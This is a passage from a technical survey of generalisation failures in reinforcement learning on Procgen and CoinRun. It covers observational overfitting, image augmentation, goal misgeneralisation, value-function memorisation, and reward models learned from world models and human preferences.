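According to Lee and colleagues, the original CoinRun has 34 backgrounds, 6 types of ground, 5 player characters and 9 moving obstacles, which gives 9,180 combinations. If all combinations are equally likely, about 98 per cent of the levels in a training set of 200 have a combination that is unique within the set, so the artwork alone is usually enough to identify a level. In a set of 16,000 levels, only about 17 per cent have a unique combination.

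Adding artwork to a small training set may therefore make memorisation easier. The extra variety helps most when the set has enough levels for the same artwork to appear with many layouts.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what they call observational overfitting, where an agent relies on parts of the image that are irrelevant to how the game works. Their main example comes from the *Sonic* benchmark, where they mapped which pixels most influenced a trained agent. The maps highlighted the timer and score in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures.

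The timer is a useful cue in training because an agent that plays a level the same way each time reaches each obstacle at about the same moment. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard during training, the mean test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the small Nature-CNN network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA. Scores typically varied by about 40 points between runs.

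Song and colleagues describe an observation with a formula:

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the true state of the game. f produces the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the player, monsters and items. g_θ produces the features specific to level θ, such as its background, and h combines the two into an image. An agent trained on a single level can learn to act on either kind of feature, but only those from f remain useful on a new level.

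In a simple control problem whose observations included irrelevant values, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of those values. Quadrupling their number would therefore roughly double the gap.

The team also removed the useful part of the observation, so that an agent could succeed only by memorising each level. Nature-CNN memorised 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA memorised 2 but not 5, and a deeper version of IMPALA failed even with 2. On CoinRun, the deeper the network, the better it played new levels, perhaps partly because deeper networks are worse at this kind of memorisation.

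The choice of network does not solve the problem, however. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them designed to recognise photographs, on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on the training levels, but only 2.5 to 6.5 on new ones.

### Testing agents on new artwork

To separate the effects of artwork and layout, Lee and colleagues trained agents on a single CoinRun level for 100 million steps, then changed only its background. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the agent reached the coin, averaged over three training runs.

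| Training method | Original background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 34.6 |
| PPO with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) | 100 | 25.3 |
| PPO with a penalty on large weights | 98.3 | 34.1 |
| PPO with greyscale images | 100 | 26.9 |
| PPO with random blocks covering parts of the image | 100 | 41.9 |
| PPO with random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation | 100 | 43.1 |
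| PPO with a random network | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| PPO with a random network and feature matching | 100 | 78.1 |

CoinRun's rules are deterministic, so the sequence of actions that solved the level in training would also have solved it with any other background. The PPO agent failed about two thirds of the time because it chose its actions from the image, and the new background changed those choices.

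The random network in the last two rows is Lee and colleagues' own method. It passes each training image through a layer of random filters before the agent sees it. The filters change the colours and textures but leave most shapes recognisable. The method draws new filters at every training iteration but leaves the images unaltered about a tenth of the time. Feature matching adds a penalty when the agent's internal features differ between the original and altered images. During testing, the agent averages its decisions over ten randomly altered copies of each image.

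Lee and colleagues then ran a larger test. Its 500 training levels used half of the backgrounds, grounds, characters and moving obstacles, and its 1,000 test levels used the other half. The random network solved 58.7 per cent of the test levels, compared with 39.8 per cent for PPO with random blocks.

Both the layouts and the artwork were new in this larger test, so the scores alone do not show which caused the failures. In the CoinRun paper, IMPALA agents solved 80.3 per cent of new levels after training on 500 levels with all the artwork available. The two experiments had different setups, but the difference in scores suggests unfamiliar artwork caused many of the failures.

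Maps of the agents' attention are consistent with this. On familiar levels, both the PPO agent and the one with the random network focused on obstacles and coins. With unfamiliar artwork, the PPO agent's attention sometimes spread across the whole image. The entropy of its maps, which measures this spread, rose from 2.77 to 3.54, while that of the agent with the random network rose from 2.28 to 2.44.

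### Image augmentation

Lee and colleagues' method is a form of data augmentation, altering training examples in ways that should not change the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, by Laskin, Lee and colleagues, compared eight simple alterations on three Procgen games. The agents trained with PPO on easy levels for 20 million steps. The table shows the mean return on unseen levels after training on 200 levels, with three runs per entry.

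| Change to the training images | BigFish | StarPilot | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 6.0 |
| Random crop | 6.7 | 24.3 | 5.2 |
| Black blocks | 3.3 | 24.5 | 5.4 |
| Coloured blocks | 3.5 | 24.5 | 5.6 |
| Random colour changes | 1.5 | 20.6 | 5.9 |
| Random filters | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| Greyscale | 2.1 | 20.6 | 5.6 |
| Mirror image | 3.5 | 20.7 | 5.4 |
| Rotation | 1.5 | 15.7 | 5.5 |

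In BigFish, cropping images helped more than doubling the number of training levels did. Agents trained on 100 levels with cropped images averaged 5.4, compared with 4.3 for agents trained on 200 levels with ordinary images. Even a score of 6.7 is poor in a game with a maximum of 40, and corresponds to a normalised return of only about 0.15.

None of the image alterations helped in Jumper with 200 training levels. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* attributes this to the game's varied layouts, since changing the image does not help an agent navigate them.

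Random filters gave the worst result in BigFish and StarPilot, although the method that worked best on CoinRun's unseen themes is based on them. Laskin and colleagues repeated the test with half of CoinRun's themes held out and found that random filters, colour changes and coloured blocks all helped more than cropping. How much an alteration helps therefore depends on what differs between the training and test levels. Standard Procgen test levels use artwork from the same collection as the training levels, so training with strange colours may hurt performance more than it helps.

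Augmentation also requires the researcher to know which differences are irrelevant. In Plunder, colour helps show which ships are enemies, so random colour changes could remove information the agent needs. When the image is rotated, the action for moving up no longer matches the upward direction in the image, which may be why rotation lowered scores in BigFish and StarPilot.

The timing of data augmentation also matters. Ko and Ok (2021) found in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that even suitable augmentation can interfere with learning the game. When they stopped augmenting partway through training, agents could lose the benefit, whereas image classifiers largely keep it. They suggest agents lose it because an agent's experience keeps changing as it learns.

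When an alteration helps only with generalisation, they train the agent on ordinary images first and add the altered ones at the end. They save a copy of the trained network, then train the original to match the copy's action probabilities on both ordinary and altered images. Training the network only to respond the same way to both versions of an image could lead it to give one fixed response to everything, and matching the saved copy prevents this. A version of the method can also determine during training whether to use an alteration at all.

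In *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman and Xue (2023) use a second network to choose how to alter the game's images. Their method, ARPO, groups similar-looking images. The second network, a generator, then redraws an image in the style of another group and is trained to favour changes that lead the agent to choose different actions. The agent learns to act the same way on the original and redrawn images. With 200 easy levels for training, ARPO did better than PPO and the method of Laskin and colleagues on many Procgen games.

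ARPO's generator has to preserve whatever matters for the task, but the only checks are that the new image looks realistic and that the generator can turn it back into the original. The generator could change one enemy colour to another in Plunder and still pass both checks, and the agent would then learn to ignore a difference that matters.

### Held-out artwork in ProcgenOOD

Lee et al. and Laskin et al. had to modify CoinRun to hold out its themes. ProcgenOOD, the US Army Research Lab's version of Procgen, allows tests of this kind in 14 of the 16 games. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning that the test examples are of a kind not seen in training. ProcgenOOD's developers include Kevin Corder and Song Park, and the original repository is `USArmyResearchLab/ProcgenOOD` on GitHub.

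Researchers choose what and how much to withhold, separately for training and testing. In the documentation's example, CoinRun agents train without about half of the backgrounds and are then tested on levels that draw from all of them, so about half of the test levels have familiar backgrounds. An agent that solved 80 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the rest would average 60 per cent. Separate scores for familiar and new backgrounds would show how much worse it does on the new ones.

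Another setting withholds some values of every type the game supports, choosing them independently for each type. CoinRun supports all four types, so if a researcher withholds half the values of each and all values are equally likely, only one test level in 16 is familiar in every respect. The test would be demanding, but the overall score would not show which change caused a failure.

The paper announced in the documentation does not appear to be out yet, so the best evidence on held-out artwork still comes from the modified versions of CoinRun.

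### When the coin moves

New artwork can't break a link between reward and a feature that is the same in every level. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to run right or to look for the coin. To separate the two, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 hard levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place the player could reach.

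The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. It differs from the more familiar failure in which an agent dies or gets stuck because it can't cope with the new level.

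This problem can be hard to see in a success rate, because an agent heading right often touches the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

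Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable to test whether the agents were heading for the wall or just moving right. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". However, its value function gave the highest estimates just before the wall.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages helped more. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the original result, then spread the coins over the last 20 per cent of each training level. With this change, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

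The 100,000 training levels varied widely in layout and artwork, but this variety didn't teach the agents to look for the coin. Varied artwork only stops agents from relying on false cues that vary in training. It can teach an agent that a particular background doesn't matter, but if the coin never moves, it can't teach the agent that the coin's position doesn't matter.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in Maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. Spreading the cheese over a larger area near the corner helped, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the area was quite large.

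In a game adapted from Heist, agents had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth collecting every key. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they no longer needed them all. The false cue in this game was the keys, which had been a useful step towards the reward in training.

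### Colour or shape

A false cue can also be part of the goal's appearance. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 tests, the agents went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where they had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Every goal in training had been both yellow and a line, so the reward did not determine which feature the agents should follow.

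*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) offers a more complicated explanation for this than a general preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They used mazes of 5 by 5 cells with no dead ends to cut the time for one training run from about 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes.

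Ramanauskas and Şimşek also corrected a flaw in the original comparison. When the program shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels, the lines became invisible about half the time and the gems about 20 per cent of the time. They redrew the objects so that both were always visible and used the same colours.

Researchers trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most agents still reached an object quickly, so the seed had changed what they pursued without making them less capable.

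The explanation seems to come from how computers store colour. Each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line from the red values alone or the green values alone. An agent that uses the green values will also respond to a green line, which may look like a preference for shape. One that uses the red values can miss the green line and go to the yellow gem.

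The backgrounds appear to influence which colour the agent uses. With Procgen's usual textures, results for red and green lines were very different. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the textures with plain black in both training and testing, the results became much more similar. They think the original backgrounds had an uneven mixture of colours, which made some colour values more useful than others for finding the line. Varied backgrounds can therefore affect which false cue an agent learns, but they do not remove the ambiguity.

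Colour values only partly explain agents' choices. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Some agents did not fit the pattern at all. In a further experiment with 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Researchers who train only a few agents would probably miss such rare behaviour.

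### Attempts to prevent the wrong goal

The simplest remedy is to add training levels in which the false cue leads the agent away from the reward, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. But if such levels are too rare, they have little effect on the average return. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1 per cent of the possible return, so training can produce an agent with an almost perfect score and the wrong goal.

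Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried to make training concentrate on these rare levels. Their method selects levels by regret:

regret = best possible return on the level − agent's return on the level

An agent that ignores a misplaced coin has high regret on that level, so the method replays the level more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets close to the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent's return will be close to the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. Prioritized Level Replay chooses levels by score, and they tested a version that uses regret as the score. Another method they tested, ACCEL, also makes small edits to levels to create new ones.

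They tested the idea in three grid games modelled on the experiments of Langosco and colleagues. In two games, ordinary training on randomly chosen levels taught agents the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels exposed the false cue; in the third, about 1 per cent was enough. In the game with cheese usually in a corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it worked in all three games with only one level in 100,000 exposing the false cue.

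In practice, a program usually has to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own attempts. This worked badly in the game with keys and chests, where high returns were rare, and ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The methods also need levels that expose the false cue. If the training set contained none, ACCEL could succeed only when its edits could create them. The reward on those levels must also be correct, and a reward from a learned model may not be.

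These games gave the agent a grid of true-or-false values instead of an image, so the results don't show how well the methods would work with Procgen's varied artwork.

*CoinRun* describes another approach, an algorithm called ACE that continues to train on the new levels after the coin has moved, without receiving any information about reward there. In an example from the paper, the ACE agent goes back for the coin where the standard agent stays stuck. The ACE agent has some experience of the changed levels, unlike the agents in a standard Procgen test.

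Brown and Young (2026) also tried to predict which goal an agent would learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they designed small mazes and trained 108 agents to find objects of different shapes and colours in them. Twelve agents trained with one goal, and the other 96 trained with one goal and then another. Each agent then had to choose between pairs of objects in 276 kinds of test maze.

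The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw in Maze. Preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second, even when the new goal had a different shape and colour. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents relied on it more and learned less about the new feature.

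Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from the order of its training goals, and it worked for kinds of training sequence that they had not used to fit it. A researcher could use such a model to identify a likely false cue before testing, but the model does not stop the agent from learning that cue. Brown and Young trained only one agent on each sequence, 108 in total, so their results don't show how much an agent's preferences would change with a different random seed.

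## How agents predict future reward across levels

A network can learn to predict from a Procgen image either the reward at the current step or the value, which is the discounted sum of all future reward. The reward at a step usually depends on something visible then, such as a fish next to the player. Value also depends on parts of the level still out of view and on how well the agent will play them.

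PPO agents learn to predict only value. World models such as Dreamer also learn to predict the reward at each step.

### How PPO trains a value function

After each batch of play, PPO calculates a target value for every image in it. The simplest target is the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect in that episode. PPO usually blends this with the network's own predictions for later steps, which makes the targets less noisy. Training then reduces the squared error:

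value loss = average of (predicted value − target value)²

The value function never chooses an action, but its errors affect the policy. At each step, PPO compares what happened with what the network had predicted:

δ = reward + γ × value of next image − value of present image

A weighted sum of these differences over the following steps gives the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the agent's usual play. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

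When a network can't distinguish two images, it gets the smallest squared error by predicting the average of their targets. Suppose two levels start with the same arrangement of platforms, but the starting value is 9 in one and 5 in the other. The best single prediction is 7, which is off by 2 for each level and adds 4 to the average squared error. If one level has a black background and the other a blue one, the network can use the colour to remove this error. That lowers the training loss, but the colour doesn't help it predict the value of a new level.

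### Why value needs facts that the policy does not

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use two levels of Ninja to illustrate the problem. The levels' opening images show the same arrangement in different colours, and the correct action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes the level with the black background in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the values at the start are about 9.76 and 9.51 respectively. An agent trained on 200 levels predicted a higher value for the shorter level, although the two opening images differed only in their artwork.

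The policy and value function usually share most of their network, so the policy can also use any feature that identifies a level. Raileanu and Fergus argue that this makes the policy depend on details of the training levels and fail on new ones. In their example, however, the values differ by only 0.25 points out of 10, so memorising levels would improve value predictions fairly little if the levels differed only in length. Differences in how often the agent dies could matter more.

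During an episode of Ninja, the value predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, as the true value does. This suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps remained. The value predicted by an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow this linear pattern.

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels had a larger value loss and did better on unseen levels. This fits the memorisation account but doesn't establish it, because adding levels would probably make values harder to fit and improve generalisation even if sharing a network did no harm.

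### Separate networks for policy and value

Their first method, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), tests the account more directly. It uses one network for the policy and another for value, and repeats these steps after each batch of play:

1. Calculate the advantage of every action from the value network's predictions.
2. Train the policy network for one pass through the batch, using PPO's usual objective and an extra task of predicting those advantages.
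3. Train the value network for nine passes with the squared-error loss, without changing the policy network.

Predicting advantage as an extra task gives the policy network a steadier training signal than the noisy policy objective alone. Raileanu and Fergus chose advantage because it compares an action with what the agent usually does from the same position. In the two Ninja levels, the starting values differ, but the advantage of a given action is about the same.

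Their second method, Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (IDAAC), adds a small network called a discriminator. It receives the policy network's features for two images from the same episode and predicts which image came first. The policy network is trained to make the discriminator as uncertain as possible, which discourages features that reveal how much of the level remains.

The table compares the methods after 25 million steps on 200 easy levels, with ten runs per game. The scores in the last column come from normalising each game's published returns with the standard constants for easy levels.

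| Method | Training levels (PPO = 100) | Unseen levels (PPO = 100) | Mean normalised return on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 0.31 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 0.45 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 0.48 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | 0.50 |

PPG did best on the training levels, but DAAC and IDAAC did better on unseen ones, as the memorisation account predicts. The discriminator added little, since the difference between DAAC and IDAAC was much smaller than the variation between runs.

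IDAAC's improvement over PPO also varied by game. It raised the return on unseen levels from 3.7 to 18.5 in BigFish and from 5.2 to 23.3 in Plunder, but made almost no difference in Maze or CaveFlyer. In StarPilot it scored 37.0, well below PPG's 47.2.

To find out which parts of DAAC mattered, Raileanu and Fergus tested two variants. One kept the separate value network but had the policy network predict value instead of advantage. The other used a single network to predict both value and advantage. Both variants generalised worse than DAAC in most games, which suggests that separating the networks and predicting advantage each helped. They give no firm theoretical reason why predicting advantage should improve generalisation.

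### How PPG separates the training

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) had already separated policy and value training, but its aim was faster learning. When the policy and value function share a network, value training can provide useful visual features for the policy, but the two objectives can also interfere with each other. Both must also make the same number of passes through each batch.

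PPG alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, it trains separate policy and value networks with PPO's usual objectives. After several policy updates, it starts an auxiliary phase, which uses all the play collected since the last one. The policy network has an extra output for predicting value, and the auxiliary phase trains it with this loss:

auxiliary loss = ½ × (predicted value − target value)² + β × change in policy

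The last term measures how far the action probabilities have moved from those at the start of the phase, and β sets the size of the penalty. The policy network can therefore learn features that help predict value while still choosing nearly the same actions. The agent uses the extra value output only for this purpose. The separate value network also gets more training in this phase.

Cobbe and colleagues found that one pass through each batch was usually enough for the policy, while the auxiliary phase benefited from about six. Running the auxiliary phase too often made results worse. They also tried a single shared network in which value training could change the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase. This network did almost as well as two separate ones, so much of PPG's benefit seems to come from separating policy and value training in time.

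*DNA* (2022) gives another reason to separate the policy and value networks: policy learning is much noisier than value learning. Its method trains each network with its own settings, then transfers knowledge from the value network to the policy network in a third phase.

PPG deliberately trains the policy network to predict value, yet it generalises much better than PPO. This suggests that value prediction does not always harm the policy's features.

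### Later tests of the memorisation account

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about the current level the features of trained Procgen agents contained. Splitting PPO's shared network in two reduced this information by 20 per cent in the policy network and raised it by 35 per cent in the value network. This supports the claim that predicting value relies more on level-specific information than choosing actions does. Separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity doesn't explain their better performance.

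Garcin and colleagues found that teaching the policy network about value improved performance only when the batches were large and varied. They conclude that the policy benefits from facts about value that hold across levels, such as the danger of an approaching enemy. A small batch makes it easier for the network to use details that identify a particular level. These results also help explain PPG. According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), if PPG makes N policy updates between auxiliary phases, each auxiliary phase has N times as much data as a policy update.

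Some of their findings conflict with earlier work. Adding advantage prediction to the policy network had no noticeable effect on performance in their experiments, although Raileanu and Fergus had found it important. Completely separating the policy and value networks improved PPO's training and test scores, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had found shared features critical in Procgen. Differences in training settings may explain the disagreement, but it is still unsafe to attribute DAAC's success to the advantage task alone.

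Separate policy and value networks can still affect each other through the agent's play. After the split, the policy network's features contained 37 per cent more information about value, even though value training no longer changed that network. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the images the agent collected. The value network's predictions determine the advantages, which change the policy and therefore what the agent sees.

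*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* points to the opposite problem, a value function that can't distinguish levels well enough. Its authors call this value mismatch. In one example, an easy and a hard level look identical at a point where the agent must choose between two actions:

| Level | Return from better action | Return from worse action |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0 |

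As the agent learns to prefer the better action, the value averaged over both levels approaches 0.6. The worse action in the easy level then gets an advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, while the better action in the hard level gets 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Individual updates can therefore push the policy in the wrong direction. In the paper's simplified model, the policy still reaches the best action, but learning can be slower and less stable.

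The proposed remedy is to give the level's index number to the value function, but not the policy, during training. In Procgen, the better of two versions raised the average return on 600 unseen levels per game by 40.8 per cent over the paper's own baseline. That baseline scored poorly in several games, including 1.87 in BigFish, so the improvement may not carry over to a well-tuned agent.

These results are compatible with the memorisation account, because the value function can use the level's identity without passing it to the policy. When the researchers also gave the level's index to the policy in a simulated walking task, returns collapsed on both training and unseen terrain. Memorisation can't fully explain that collapse, since it would not normally prevent the agent from learning its training levels.

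Unstable value estimates may also contribute to the problem. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reports that a method for keeping value estimates from growing too large helped most in games with varied images and layouts. The large gains in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot could also come from the frequent rewards in those games, which the paper gives as a reason.

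Evidence from robotics suggests that value functions can overfit outside Procgen too. In *WCM* (2026), a robot-control model's performance under unfamiliar conditions improved during training and then fell. With every value prediction fixed at zero, the model did better under unfamiliar conditions at a similar level of skill under familiar ones.

### What a CoinRun value function responds to

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton and colleagues directly examined the value function of a PPO agent. They trained the agent for about 2 billion steps on the original version of CoinRun, with a new level in every episode. The coin is the only reward, so they could read the value as the discounted probability of finishing the level. The agent failed only about one level in 200.

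Researchers used attribution, a method that divides a network's output among the features that produced it. The method scales the activity in one layer from zero to its actual level and measures how each feature changes the predicted value along the way. They then grouped features that worked together and looked at the images that activated each group most strongly. Some groups responded to coins and usually raised the predicted value, while others responded to saws or enemies and usually lowered it.

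Artwork sometimes caused errors even in this well-trained network. The predicted chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for one step when a curved yellow-brown background shape appeared next to a wall, apparently because the network mistook it for a coin. In another level, the prediction fell from 94 to 85 per cent when the player's grey-blue character crouched against a mottled background and looked like a saw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

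To check their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues edited the network to remove the feature they had identified as a saw detector. Saws then killed the agent in 12.76 per cent of levels, up from 0.37 per cent, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. When they instead made saws invisible to the original network, saws killed the agent in 32.20 per cent of levels, so the edited network must still have had other ways to detect them.

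They then tested what they call the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features people can interpret tend to arise only when the training levels are varied enough. They trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers independently judged whether each of eight features per network focused on the same kind of object and affected the value in a sensible way. The table averages their judgements and the networks' results on unseen levels.

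| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 |

When agents trained on 100 levels, the predicted value rose smoothly during an episode, and the features behind it responded to irrelevant background objects. This matches what Raileanu and Fergus later saw in Ninja. Interpretability didn't always improve with generalisation, though. As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, the networks completed more unseen levels but didn't become easier to interpret.

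The ratings were also subjective, and they ranged from 3.75 to 52.5 per cent for the networks trained on 100 levels. The raters did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from how smoothly its predicted value rose. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have biased the result. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and tested it on only one game.

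### Predicting the reward of each step

A world model needs to predict immediate reward because the agent trains on imagined play, where no real game supplies a score. Dreamer's world model compresses the images and actions so far into an internal state. One part of the network predicts the next state, and other parts use the internal state to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same parts for three recent designs based on Dreamer.

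The reward predictor learns to predict the true reward recorded from the game. As *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes, Dreamer trains all these parts together by adding up their losses. The reward predictor can therefore influence what the internal state contains. A reward model learned from preferences instead gets its targets from judgements of play.

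Newer reward models predict a probability for each of many possible rewards instead of a single number. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), a reproduction of Dreamer 4 predicts eight rewards at a time, assigning probabilities to 255 possible ranges for each. This lets the network represent uncertainty between no reward and a large one, whereas a single number might be an average that never occurs in the game.

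Identifying the level helps a network less when it predicts immediate reward, because touching a coin earns 10 points whether the level took 24 steps or 50. Hilton and colleagues point out that every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so a network could attribute part of the reward to the wall. A reward predictor could also make this mistake and predict a reward at the wall after the coin has moved.

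The agent MuZero plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and actions without reconstructing the image, so the model can leave out useful details. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on 500 hard Procgen levels for 30 million frames. Its mean normalised return on unseen levels was 0.50. Adding image reconstruction raised this to 0.57, and training the model to predict its own future internal states raised it to 0.64.

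To see what the original model retained, Anand and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct images from the model's internal states. In Chaser, the states encoded the player's exact position at the present step, but not when the model predicted five steps ahead. A model with this defect could correctly predict the reward for an orb the player is about to collect, yet fail to predict rewards several steps away. The extra training tasks barely helped with 10 training levels but helped substantially with 100 or more, so the agent still needed varied experience to benefit much from them.

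These scores don't measure how often the reward predictor is wrong on a new level. A poor result could also come from errors in planning, the value function or the predicted movements of objects. Dreamer's published Procgen scores are even less informative because Hafner and colleagues trained it on all levels.

*Imagined Autocurricula* comes closer to the standard test. Its reward predictor learns from recorded play on 200 levels, and the agent uses the average prediction of several output heads. The agent scored 6.20 on unseen CoinRun levels, compared with 5.31 for the best method that learned directly from the recordings. However, imagined play always starts from an image of a training level, and the test on unseen levels uses the real game without the reward predictor. The score is therefore only weak evidence of the predictor's accuracy on new levels.

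A direct test would compare predicted and true rewards on recorded play from unseen levels, with separate results for steps that earn a reward. In the original CoinRun, an episode lasts about 128 steps on average, so a predictor that always outputs zero would be right on more than 99 per cent of steps while missing every coin.

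## How visual style enters a reward model learned from preferences

A reward model learned from preferences, unlike the reward predictor in a world model, has to infer reward from judgements about which of two stretches of play is better. A judgement doesn't identify the frame or object that decided it, so the model can fit the judgement using any difference between the two stretches, including the background.

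### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this kind of training on Atari games and simulated robots. Their method runs three processes in parallel:

1. The agent plays, and a standard algorithm improves its policy using the reward model's output in place of the game's score.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this play, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or skips the pair.
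3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

The Atari agents learned from about 5,500 human comparisons per game. Christiano and colleagues also ran versions in which a program replaced the person and always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Such simulated judgements require no human labelling, and they let researchers check the learned reward against the real one.

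The reward model gives a number r(o) for each observation o. Adding these numbers over clips A and B gives two sums, R_A and R_B. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, converts the sums into the probability that the judge prefers A:

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss, averaged over the comparisons:

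loss = −log P(the clip that the judge preferred)

If R_A is 2 higher than R_B, the predicted probability that the judge chose A is 88 per cent. The loss is 0.13 if the judge chose A and 2.13 if the judge chose B.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. If the clips have the same length, adding 5 to every frame's reward raises both sums equally, so the comparisons can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the model's rewards to average zero before training the agent on them.

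### Learning from ranked games

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced a simpler method, T-REX, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX starts from recorded games, or demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, and needs no judgements while the agent trains. For Atari, the team used 12 demonstrations from a PPO agent at different stages of training, which give 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs.

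Sixty-six examples are very few for a neural network, so T-REX cuts the demonstrations into snippets of 50 to 100 frames and trains on 6,000 pairs of snippets. Each snippet gets the rank of the whole game it came from. The snippet from the better game never starts at an earlier time step than the other. This avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the end of a bad one, and it encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses. PPO then trains a new agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

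The new agent beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. It averaged 221 points in Breakout, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but scored nothing in Hero.

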